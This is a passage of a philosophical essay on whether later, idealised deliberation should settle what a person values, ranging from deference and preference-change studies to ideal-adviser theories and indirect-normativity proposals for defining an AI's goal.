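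Arntzenius uses the weaker principle against Jeffrey's decision theory, whose followers take one box in Newcomb's problem while knowing that they will later wish they had taken both. Schwarz replies that a similar wish can be harmless. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket gives a woman an even chance of winning $1,000, and a clerical error gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning it without a ticket. By the time she learns whether she has won, she will have forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she saved the dollar. She can therefore be certain that she will wish she hadn't bought the ticket, yet she should clearly buy it.

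The stronger, conditional form of the principle still holds in this example. If she will later rate not buying at $1,000, she will have won, and winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her today. The averaged form fails because buying the ticket affects what she is likely to learn. Marta avoids this problem because she finishes deliberating before she signs with anyone.

### Giving one's later self power of attorney

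Even the conditional form is too demanding when a person has good judgement but isn't sure of it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert *modest*. Reflection requires us to suppose that her opinions are the expert ones and then adopt them exactly, including her doubts about whether they are the expert ones. We can't share those doubts while supposing that they are.

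Suppose Marta thinks there is a 50% chance that the publisher's job suits her. She knows that a month of thought will raise this to 90% if the job does suit her and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. If she now supposes that she will end up at 90%, she should be certain on that supposition that the job suits her, because she would reach 90% only if it did. This violates Reflection. She also violates the averaged condition, because her expected later probability is 55% and her present one is 50%. But she still has good reason to defer to her later probability, because in both cases it will be closer to the truth and will lead her to the better job.

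Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions. To defer to someone is to prefer, whatever the decision, to let her opinions settle it, as if one were giving her power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*:

E[X | her estimate of X is at least *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity X and every number *t*.

If someone to whom one defers has a high estimate of something, one should expect it to be high, but not necessarily as high as she estimates. In the essay *Local Trust*, for example, Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but she would still make better choices on one's behalf than one would make alone. Dorst and colleagues prove that deferring in their sense amounts to expecting the other person's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own.

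For Marta, the quantity that matters is how much better the publisher's job is than the school's. If a verdict for the publisher would lead her to expect its job to be at least as good as the school's, the bracket in the formula for D's advantage can't be negative, so D is at least as good as the school. She doesn't need to believe that her later ratings will be the right size.

People can also defer to someone on some questions but not others. Dorst and colleagues mention trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, Marta might trust her later self about the hours in publishing but not about how much prestige matters.

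This kind of power of attorney covers only opinions. In Dorst and colleagues' definition, the expert supplies the probabilities and the person who defers supplies the utilities, so a later Marta who used her authority to pursue a new love of prestige would exceed it. To extend it to changes of value, Marta has to treat the worth of each job as a quantity that her later ratings estimate, as the evidential reading does. On the constitutive reading, if the memoir belongs in the right deliberation, the later rating of 9 determines what the job is worth to her, even tonight.

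### People who correct their own choices

Whether later ratings deserve this trust is partly an empirical question. If thinking reveals what people already value, separate periods of thought should produce similar, lasting results. Results may also last if thinking changes what people value, but they will then depend on what people happened to read or hear. Results that soon fade or vary from day to day are poor evidence that thinking did either.

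In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for their retirement. The students saw the same gambles in seven formats, such as a two-stage lottery and the equivalent one-stage lottery. The researchers then showed them pairs of their own choices that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. Students could change either choice, both or neither. As a check, the researchers also asked about some choices that already agreed.

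Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and their circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. They made conflicting choices agree 46.0% of the time but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't simply changing their answers because somebody had asked.

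One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment plan depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, which suggests that the option they gave up really matters to some people.

The reasons students gave for their revisions are harder to interpret. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake when they first chose, and in 38.4% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the axioms, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences better. But students who gave the second answer may have meant that their preferences themselves had changed.

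The students also had to make many of the corrections twice. The average number of circular patterns per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, had risen to 0.8 by the start of the second, and then fell to 0.2. There is some evidence that the students were approaching the same preferences each time. Among those who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, choices matched across sessions 72.5% of the time before reconsideration and 77.7% after it, a small improvement for so much questioning.

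The questions may also have pushed students towards consistency. Benjamin and colleagues regret having written that a student chose one way "but" chose another way elsewhere, because "but" suggests an error. They also review related experiments, whose results vary with the method. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first let people select general rules for their choices, and people selected the standard axioms about 85% of the time. When a choice then broke a rule they had selected, people revised the choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people who were given arguments for and against one of the axioms found the argument against it more compelling. If the outcome depends this much on how people reconsider, it is hard to maintain that reconsidering only uncovers preferences they already had.

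### Ratings that shift and then fade

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2007), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues studied a choice much like Marta's. They asked 28 students in Los Angeles to rate features of jobs, such as a short commute or a cubicle, from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and allowed little holiday, but came with an 18-minute commute and a private office. The other paid $800 more than the average and allowed more holiday, but came with a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students rated the features again right after choosing, and once more a week later, after reading that both companies had moved out of state.

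By the time they chose a job, their ratings had shifted to favour it. If they took the job with the cubicle, for example, they now minded cubicles less. A combined score for how strongly the ratings supported the chosen job rose from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from the starting level. In a second experiment, 82 students each made two such choices. Three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting level within about 15 minutes. The group that chose the better-paid job with the cubicle did not, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

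These shifts look like a way of making a close decision feel clear. They strengthened the students' initial leanings and didn't reverse them, so they wouldn't usually lead someone to the wrong job. But Marta's rating of a job when she picks it is poor evidence of how much it is worth to her. If she gave up a lot then to secure the publisher's job, she could regret it a week later. It would be safer for her to pick a job, wait a week, and then rate the jobs again.

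The choices in these experiments were imaginary, and the students had no reason to think about them afterwards. Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting changes when the features are unfamiliar or when people keep thinking about a decision. Marta has never worked in publishing and would be thinking about the choice for a month, so her ratings might not return to their original levels.

Putting off the decision doesn't prevent such shifts. For *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Pham and colleagues asked 50 students to study a libel case but not to decide it until a more senior judge had ruled. The students' assessments of the separate arguments still moved towards one side before they gave a verdict. The same happened in further experiments when the task was only to memorise or understand the case.

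An earlier study by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found that people who had reached a decision had trouble remembering how they had assessed the arguments beforehand. This makes it hard to tell by introspection whether deliberation revealed a person's values or changed them. If Marta can't remember how much she minded the commute before she chose, she may honestly report that she never minded it. The Cornell students' reports that they had made a mistake deserve some caution for the same reason.

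### Verdicts that vary from day to day

Deliberation may also make people's answers less consistent. Kellogg Insight's *The Downside of Deliberating* (2010) describes experiments by the psychologists Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis in which people rated the same things twice. In one experiment, some students rated jellybeans by their first reaction, while others thought hard and explained their ratings in writing. Both groups tasted and rated the jellybeans again 40 minutes later, and the students who had thought hard changed their ratings more.

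In another experiment, 73 people rated eight paintings, half from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. People who deliberated were just as good at telling the better paintings from the worse ones, but their ratings were less consistent. A third experiment asked 90 people to rate apartments. Deliberation reduced consistency when a description listed nine features but made no difference when it listed three. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think people who deliberate weigh the features differently each time.

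The experiments don't establish Nordgren's conclusion that too much thinking leads people away from their true preferences, because a consistent rating can be consistently wrong. Someone might prefer the publisher every time she thinks of its handsome lobby, and be miserable working there. If two separate months of thought would each lead Marta to the better job four times in five, with unrelated errors, they would lead to the same job 68% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for her sister's forecast. Her verdicts therefore can't be highly reliable if they often disagree, but perfect agreement wouldn't show whether they are always right or always wrong.

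There is similar evidence about moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given features such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session.

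On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone's answers vary independently and she departs from her usual one 20% of the time, her answers on two occasions will conflict 32% of the time. Answers were less stable when a comparison involved more trade-offs, which fits the apartment experiment. They were also somewhat less stable when people took longer, though people may take longer because they are already torn.

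Some of this variation was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's other choices. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, whereas purely random errors should cause as much disagreement after a day as after a week. The correlation between time apart and agreement was weak, at −0.12, but some people changed a good deal. About half of the participants, those with the steadier answers, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired.

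Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish a considered change of mind from fatigue. This is a problem for anyone training an AI system on such choices. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, a system trained on one session usually predicted later answers less and less well. Its designers would want it to follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

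Reasons would help Marta too. If she ends her month preferring the publisher because its staff choose their own hours, she can check whether that would have mattered to her at the start. If it would have, she has learned something about the job that matters by her original values. If she can say only that the school has come to seem dull since she read the memoir, she has less reason to think she was wrong before.

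## Which deliberation counts as idealised

Whether Marta should read the editor's memoir depends on what she means by "after a month's thought", since she expects to reach a different verdict if she reads it than if she doesn't. On the constitutive reading, the right deliberation is what makes a verdict correct, so she can't decide whether to read the memoir by asking which verdict is correct.

Anyone who talks of thinking longer has to settle at least six things:

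| What to settle | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Marta as she is tonight | Marta after a holiday |
| Duration | A month | Until her view has stayed the same for a week |
| Information | What she can learn by visiting and reading | Every fact about both jobs |
| Company | Alone | With her sister |
| Permitted changes to her | New beliefs only | A better memory, more patience, new tastes |
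| Reading off the verdict | The job she picks on the last day | The job she would then advise tonight's Marta to take |

With only two possibilities for each, there are 2⁶ = 64 deliberations. Many of them would probably agree, but even the last row can make a difference. Suppose the month makes Marta so expert in publishing that the publisher's training year would bore her. She would then pick the school for herself, but she might still advise tonight's Marta, who would enjoy the training, to sign with the publisher.

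### Ideal advisers

Several philosophers have defined what is good for a person by what an idealised version of that person would want. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), the idealised version is an adviser. Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and his counterpart A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows all the facts about A's constitution, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it, supposing he were about to be in A's position. A+ has no use for a guidebook, for example, because he knows everything in it, but he may well want A to have one.

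Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie's idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to drink them.

This sounds like a constitutive view, but Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings are what make clear fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. In this case the adviser's verdict is much like evidence, and Lonnie can get evidence in other ways. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy 7-Up and feels better the next morning. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without learning why. Railton thinks people often learn what is good for them in this way, though not reliably.

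*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) proposes that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This leaves open which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis requires a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact, while Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs.

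Michael Smith sets more demanding conditions. Smith (2009) holds that to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it if one were fully rational, that is, beyond any criticism that reason could support. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that being fully rational in this sense includes making one's desires systematically justifiable, but argues that rational deliberation doesn't require this. If Hills is right, Marta could love teaching and hate meetings, have no principle that connects the two, and still be perfectly rational.

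### Objections to the adviser

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. One of his reasons is that having some experiences can prevent a person from having others. Someone who has had many first kisses in order to compare them can't find out what the next one would be like for a person who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, an adviser who had lived through Marta's whole career at the publisher couldn't then experience the school as a newcomer to working life would.

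The adviser could forget each career before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembers twenty careers may be a poor judge of how one of them feels to a person who has had no other. She could instead study detailed descriptions of the careers without living through them. That avoids the interference, but she then needs settled values to judge the descriptions by, and Marta hoped the deliberation would supply those. Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts of well-being the most plausible available.

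The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that the adviser has any authority over the person. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports her further argument that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Suppose Marta is timid and would like to be bolder. An adviser who adds facts to her timid motives may simply recommend the familiar school. Beaulieu replies that a person's motives include her personal ideals. That seems right, but the adviser then has both Marta's timidity and her wish to be bold, and we still need to know which should prevail.

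In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the adviser by arguing that a more rational version of a person is too closely tied to her actual psychology to give her reasons unconnected with her motives. This is more plausible for an adviser who knows the publisher's hours than for one with unlimited powers of thought.

David Enoch also objects that the move to idealised desires is ad hoc. If desires make things good, he argues, the natural view is that a person's actual desires do so, and philosophers turn to informed desires only because actual ones give implausible answers. Sobel replies that people can feel alienated from their actual desires too. They also ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't see the desires they form from the answers as foreign. And if Marta wants the publisher's job because she has a false picture of it, there is a sense in which she doesn't really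 want that job. Enoch responds in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* by returning to the fact that these theories privilege some of a person's responses over others.

Sobel's reply justifies giving Marta an accurate understanding of each job. It doesn't determine whether she should think alone or with others, or how she should weigh the colleagues at the school against the pay at the publisher once she understands both jobs.

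Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, concentrates on things that are good for their own sake. In one example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If we can't tell whether the idealised David would send him there without first knowing that music is good for him, the account is circular. If we can tell from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present attitudes, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we can tell only because the idealised David would love music, it is unclear why that matters to the actual David if he feels nothing for it.

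This last objection is weak if David would enjoy the festival as soon as he heard the band, because he would then benefit just as Sobel's reluctant eater benefits from pineapple. It is stronger if he would enjoy the festival only after the idealisation had changed his tastes.

### The galaxy-sized adviser and the egoist novel

The choice of procedure would matter much less for an agent with an explicitly written goal. If an engineer writes "make as many paperclips as possible" into a robot's program as its goal, we can give the robot more information and faster processors, then check that the goal is still the same. Marta has no such line of code. She has a tangle of wishes, habits, principles and moods, and she wants deliberation to turn it into a ranking. On the constitutive reading, her values are whatever comes out of the deliberation, so we can't require it to preserve them. But we can't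 accept just any ranking, since a blow to the head might also give her a new one.

Full information is the most common requirement, and it alone would change Marta enormously. No human brain could hold all the facts, so the fully informed Marta in this example has a brain the size of a galaxy. Her ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines, and the light passing between them computes something for which tonight's Marta has no concept. The fully informed Marta explains that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Tonight's Marta would rather create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but the fully informed Marta warns her that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, tonight's Marta would agree if she went through the same changes. But she can't tell from this whether the changes would show her something precious or just replace her with somebody who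 has alien tastes.

Ordinary books can raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who learns this about the novel can reasonably regard it as brainwashing, even though he would think it had opened his eyes if he read it. He already knows how reading it would change his views, so a better prediction won't help him decide whether his ideal deliberation includes reading it.

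He could ask whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who can persuade people of anything is a poor guide to what they should value. But people also come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few regard that as manipulation. And the novel may work only because of its particular story, so it could pass this test and still be brainwashing.

We could try to separate good procedures from bad ones by a standard that doesn't depend on Marta's attitudes, by her present attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have after idealisation, but each approach has problems.

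### A procedure chosen without her attitudes

Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on Marta. It prevents mistakes about means, such as Lonnie's about the milk, and leaves her nothing more to learn.

But many of the conflicts that people hope to resolve by deliberating aren't about facts. Someone may want a colleague to fail, wish that she didn't want it, and already know everything relevant. If no single fact can settle how Marta should weigh colleagues against money, it is hard to see how all the facts together could. It is also unclear whether a fully informed mind can judge what is good for the less informed being it grew from. A dog given enough extra memory and intelligence could become a galaxy-sized mind too, but few owners would let that mind decide whether to have the dog put down. Anyone who relies on the galaxy-sized Marta has to explain why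 her case is different.

So we need further conditions. One popular proposal is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But she could reach a fit by giving up either principles or judgements, and the proposal doesn't determine how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. We trust the balance that works in physics and mathematics because it leads to truths there, but that reason doesn't carry over to Marta's good, since on the constitutive reading there are no truths about it until the procedure has finished.

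Another proposal is to have many copies of Marta argue, bargain and vote, but then we have to choose the voting rules and decide whether the copies should be calm. If Marta is angry about how publishers treat their authors, a calm copy will probably give that anger less weight. So we have to make value judgements of our own to specify the procedure in enough detail to produce a verdict, and the facts don't show that ours are the right ones.

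### The procedure she now favours

We could base these choices on Marta's present attitudes. If she trusts calm reflection and long talks with her sister, her ideal deliberation includes them. Rosati's own proposal, as Sobel describes it, similarly appeals to the desires a person would have under conditions that she finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal also appeals in part to what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be.

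Marta may be as torn about procedures as she is about jobs. On some days she trusts her calm judgement, and on others she suspects that calm makes her timid. Telling her to settle this by the best procedure is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one using the best rule. If she already follows some implicit method for working out her values, we may only need to carry it through to the end. But there may be no single method if her choice varies with the weather and what she last read.

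It is also unclear why her attitudes to procedures should outrank her other attitudes. A spiteful desire and the desire to be rid of it are both desires. Sobel notes that Smith once made a similar complaint about theories that favour second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger.

The most serious problem is that this approach makes Marta's present views about procedure infallible. Suppose she favours working out everything from a few simple principles, and then learns that this would lead her to abandon her oldest friends. She would reasonably count that against the procedure. But if the procedure she favours tonight defines what is good for her, she has to conclude that she should abandon them. Somebody else may favour a procedure that fixes his beliefs early and ignores all later evidence, and we would have to accept its result as well. We want to object that he wouldn't choose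 that procedure if he thought about it properly.

### The procedure she would favour

That objection appeals to idealised attitudes. On this approach, the right procedure is the one Marta would choose if she were idealised. But we then have to say how to idealise her before she chooses. If we say "in the way she would choose if she were idealised", the definition is circular.

Requiring only that Marta would approve of a procedure after going through it would allow far too many procedures. A month with the memoir would leave her eager to work in publishing and grateful that she had read it, while a month without it would leave her committed to the school and glad that she hadn't. Even brainwashing could meet the requirement, since a skilled brainwasher could make his victims approve of it.

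A mixture of present and idealised attitudes doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Marta's good is whatever ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that ten further copies, also given a thousand years, would approve each step. We could always ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, and each addition might catch a mistake the others missed. Marta faced a similar regress when deciding how long to decide, but she could accept a roughly good amount of thought because each hour brought some gain and some loss. That solution isn't available here, because the procedure is supposed to define what counts as a gain.

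### Two books in two orders

Even if a procedure gives Marta a fixed set of information, its verdict may depend on the order in which she receives it. Suppose she rates both jobs at 5 and plans to read two books, the editor's memoir and a teacher's. The first book she reads raises her rating of the job it describes by 4. She becomes attached to that job and reads the second book more sceptically, so it raises her rating of the other job by only 2, and she ends up preferring the job she read about first.

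| Order of reading | School | Publisher | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's memoir, then editor's | 9 | 7 | School |
| Editor's memoir, then teacher's | 7 | 9 | Publisher |

She has read the same two books in both cases, so requiring her to read everything doesn't favour either verdict.

The order in which a person receives evidence doesn't affect her conclusion if she updates on it correctly. Suppose the editor's memoir doubles the odds that the publisher is the better job, and the teacher's memoir divides them by three. If Marta starts from even odds, she ends at 2 to 3 in either order. So if the order of the books changes her verdict, either she has updated badly, or the order has affected what she noticed, or the books have changed what she values. On the evidential reading, she can regard the first two as faults to correct. On the constitutive reading, a change in her values may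 be part of the right deliberation, in which case she has no grounds for calling either order mistaken.

Each job averages 8 over the two orders, so averaging gives Marta no verdict. With more books, one job might have a higher average, but ten books have 3,628,800 orders, and we would have to decide whether they all count equally.

### Hoping that the procedures agree

Perhaps the order of the books stops mattering after enough thought, and all reasonable procedures converge on one verdict. Smith once expected a stronger convergence, in which all fully rational creatures would want the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes him as claiming that statements about reasons can be true only if this convergence would occur, and that we have grounds for some confidence that it would. Sobel finds the support for both claims inadequate. Smith (2024), in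 *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, has since rejected his earlier account of what makes intrinsic desires open to rational criticism, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

Smith wanted convergence for moral reasons. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium in which Lewis's definition first appeared, Smith compares caring about justice with loving a city. A citizen of Leningrad has no grounds for disapproving of a Berliner who loves Berlin, since each loves the city he grew up in. If caring about justice were like that, Smith argues, we could dislike people who don't care about it but couldn't say they were mistaken.

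Marta's preference for a job is more like loving a city. It would be enough if her own possible deliberations led to the same preference, even if some rational creatures didn't want to teach. Railton's account gives some reason to expect agreement where trial and error works well, as with food, sleep and company. So in most of her deliberations Marta would probably reject a job that ruined her health, but she might reach different conclusions about the value of prestige.

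Agreement wouldn't prove that the verdict was right, either. Every version of Marta that thought for long enough, however carefully, might come to accept the same appealing but mistaken idea. We also can't say that the procedures converge until we have decided which ones count, which includes ruling out the blow to the head.

Someone might argue that Marta should assume the procedures converge, because if they disagree, no choice is better than any other and she has nothing to lose. This argument is reasonable if she has no firm views. But if she already cares deeply about teaching, she could give up something she values for a verdict that depended on which book she picked up first.

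### Acting where most procedures agree

A more cautious rule is to follow the procedures only where most of them agree. Suppose Marta considers three deliberations reasonable, and they rank the school (A), the publisher (B) and the archive (C) as follows:

| Deliberation | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | A | B | C |
| With her sister | B | C | A |
| With both memoirs | C | A | B |

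Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. So a simple majority gives her circular preferences, although each deliberation is consistent. With three jobs, she can prevent this by requiring agreement from more than two thirds of the procedures. A cycle would then need more than two thirds of them to agree with each of its three comparisons. On average, each procedure would have to agree with more than two of the comparisons, but a consistent ranking can agree with at most two.

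Under this stricter rule all three jobs are unranked, so she needs a default, as she did when thinking longer didn't settle anything. The rule also requires her to count procedures. If she treats reading the memoirs in the morning and reading them in the evening as separate deliberations, the third ranking gets twice the weight. If she requires unanimity, the count doesn't matter, but a single absurd procedure on the list can then block every conclusion.

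The rule is most useful for excluding options. If every deliberation Marta could take seriously would lead her to reject spending her life eating bricks, then doing so would be a mistake, even if those deliberations led to different conclusions about everything else.

### Tolerating vagueness

We could also accept that "idealised" is vague. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, an evening of sums would clearly improve on Marta's present thinking, and a blow to the head clearly wouldn't. This is a good answer to someone who demands an exact definition before agreeing that anything is better or worse for her.

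It doesn't help when the verdict depends on the vague part. If the memoir is a borderline case and determines which job she would pick, then on the constitutive reading there may be no fact about which job is better for her. She will have to choose, and her choice will partly settle what she values.

This can happen even at the end of an ideal deliberation. Suppose Marta should do whatever she would choose with full information, and she now has it. When she asks what to choose, the answer is whatever she would choose now. If she waits to find out what that is before choosing, she will never choose. At some point she has to choose without trying to match a further standard.

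On this view, Marta's idealised selves are advisers, and she decides how much authority to give them. If all of them turned out cruel, she could refuse to follow them and try to become someone else. She would care about the result of this choice, unlike a choice between two identical tins of soup. But this gives her less than she wanted from D, since she hoped to learn which job to take and must now decide whose opinion to accept.

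### What the evidential reading requires

On the evidential reading, Marta only needs a deliberation that is better than her judgement tonight, and she doesn't have to identify a uniquely right one. By the earlier formula for even odds, a month of visits that leads to the better job four times in five is worth 6.5, and a month of reading that does so seven times in ten is worth 6, compared with 5 for signing tonight. She loses 0.5 if she chooses reading over visits, but still does better than by signing tonight. On the constitutive reading, these success rates have no meaning until we say which deliberation is the right one.

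Dependence on order is still a problem, but she can measure it. If one job is better, then whenever two reading orders give opposite verdicts, exactly one is right. If they disagree in a fraction *d* of decisions like hers, their average accuracy can be at most 1 − *d*/2. With disagreement in a fifth of cases, their average accuracy could still be as high as 90%. If they always disagree, it is exactly 50%.

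She can also avoid the circle by judging a procedure on something other than whether following it would lead her to approve of it. She can check whether her earlier long deliberations led to jobs she was content in, or whether people who visited an office before signing left less often. Such checks could give her reason to trust later ratings that differ from her present ones, even if she doesn't consider the later ratings exactly right.

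This reading requires some fact that makes the verdict correct. Railton's facts about health and satisfaction can do this when the question is whether the publisher's hours would exhaust her, but they are less help in choosing between two party songs.

Suppose Marta could consult a ghostly copy of herself, no cleverer than she is, that can sit unseen in both workplaces for years. She would have very good reason to trust its report on the hours and the boredom. If the ghost then enlarged its mind, made thousands of copies of itself and founded a civilisation to study the question, she would have less and less reason to trust its advice, because she couldn't tell whether it was still answering her question. On the evidential reading, she can take the advice from the early years and ignore the rest, but the constitutive reading would require her to explain why the right deliberation ended after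 those years.

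## Defining an AI's goal by a hypothetical deliberation

If Marta had an AI that acted for her, its designers couldn't list everything she wants, but they could define its goal by a deliberation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the basic definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. For any possible world *w*, meaning a complete way that things could go,

U(*w*) = how good she would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

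The AI then tries to bring about a world where U is high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry, contrasts it with specifying an AI's values directly.

The definition can be exact even though nobody will carry out this reflection or can calculate how it would end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. There is exactly one such number, though the upper limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits and no computer could count the primes below it. We can still make sensible bets about *n*. Only about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers below the limit is prime, so we can be sure that *n* is less than half the limit, and without further information we should give even odds that *n* is odd. The hope is that an AI could treat U in the same way, as a fixed quantity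 that it can estimate but not compute.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early proposal of this kind. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but you know that it is in box B. Handing him box A would give him what he asked for without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. This example is a case of D in which the deliberation adds a single fact.

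It is much harder to say what Fred would want an AI's code to look like, because he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might have given up most of his present beliefs. Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that leads from Fred's present mind to an answer. He warns that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition doesn't make it one. For example, a procedure could replace Fred with a potted plant in a simulation and treat the waving of its leaves as his wishes.

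Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would agree at once that he wants box B, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

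The AI's goal would be humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers the diamond example, and thinking faster would let Fred see an easier way to reach a banana than his system of ropes and sticks. To explain the clause about the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, so it isn't part of Fred's volition. Growing up further together means that the AI should model people influencing one another, instead of each person thinking alone.

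The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A majority isn't enough, since a strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's extrapolated wishes are too hard to predict or too muddled, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

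Yudkowsky would let one person act on a guess about what another would choose after longer thought only if little further thought were needed to reach that choice. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for each other's good. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a very powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it.

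The proposal also requires the AI to extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish, which raises the problem of circular idealisation. Yudkowsky describes the dynamic only as "something complicated". His essay describes what a good extrapolation would be like, but a programmer couldn't use it to write a definition of U.

### A goal written as a program

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a definition of an AI's goal that a programmer could in principle write. He presented it as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

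The definition begins with a model of a person. Researchers would record what information reaches someone's brain and how she responds, and the definition would select the simplest model that fits the records. Nobody would need to understand how the brain works. A small mistake in a model of a brain may make the model behave very strangely, but the definition would not select such a model because it would fit the records badly.

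The definition then places this model in a simulated environment with a computer of almost unlimited power. If the person is Marta, the simulated Marta could think for centuries, make copies of herself to argue with, and build any tools she wanted, including AIs. If the people who write the definition can't settle a philosophical question before someone else builds a dangerous AI, they can leave it to the simulated Marta, who has no deadline.

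When she has finished, she outputs a number, which is the utility the AI tries to maximise. The program takes no input, but the AI's behaviour could still affect the number, because the simulated Marta could use her computer to work out what happens in the outside world, including what the AI does there. She could settle on a standard, examine the world, and give it a mark between 0 and 1.

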